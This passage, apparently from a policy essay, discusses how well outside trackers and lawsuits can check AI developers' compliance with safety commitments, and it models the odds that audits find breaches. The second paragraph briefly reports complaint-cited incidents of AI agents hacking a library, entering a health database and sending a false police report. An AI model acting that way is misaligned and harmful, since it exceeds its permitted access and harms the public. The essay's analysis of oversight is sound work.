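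A subpoena doesn't guarantee full access either. In its complaint, California describes OpenAI's response as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The attorney general's office says the full scale of the problem is still unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the state is right about this, a tracker with no legal powers could expect even less when the answers are embarrassing.

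A few days earlier, the nonprofit Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups filed a private suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by citing press reports of AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Anyone could have compiled this list from the news. The complaint covers more companies than the state's suit, but the list could include only incidents that someone had already noticed and reported.

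Neither suit directly tests compliance with a safety framework. The title page of California's complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition includes unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could be part of such a case. But the state's opening allegations concern public assurances and internal policies that outsiders can't read. The state could win or lose whether or not OpenAI followed every clause of its published framework.

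### The case for light tracking

A defender of light tracking could accept all of this and answer that nobody should expect a light check to prove compliance. It is cheap enough to repeat every month for every developer, and its results can help people decide where to pay for a deeper one. An auditor could start from the precise question raised by the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and the state's investigation of OpenAI began with an attack that was already public.

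In the earlier example, developers broke 20 of 100 commitments, including six of the ten that failed the light check. Suppose an auditor can afford ten thorough checks, each with a 90% chance of finding a breach if there is one. If the auditor chooses ten commitments at random, the checks will find 1.8 breaches on average, because an average of two of the ten will be broken. If the auditor chooses the ten that failed the light check, the checks will find 5.4 on average. Using the light check to choose therefore triples the number of breaches found for the same money, even though the light check alone misses 14 of the 20.

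Checking more often helps less than it seems to, because each check lacks access to the same information. A tracker that can't see the training logs in January can't see them in February either, so it may miss the same breach in twelve monthly checks. If each check instead had an independent 30% chance of finding the breach, twelve would find it 99% of the time. Repeated checks are good for catching changes, such as a moved deadline or a paragraph removed from a framework.

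Since developers may shift their effort towards whatever a tracker checks, the auditor should reserve some thorough checks for commitments that passed the light check. If it examines seven of the ten failures and three passes chosen at random, it can expect to find 4.2 breaches instead of 5.4, but developers can no longer assume that a commitment that passes the light check won't be examined further.
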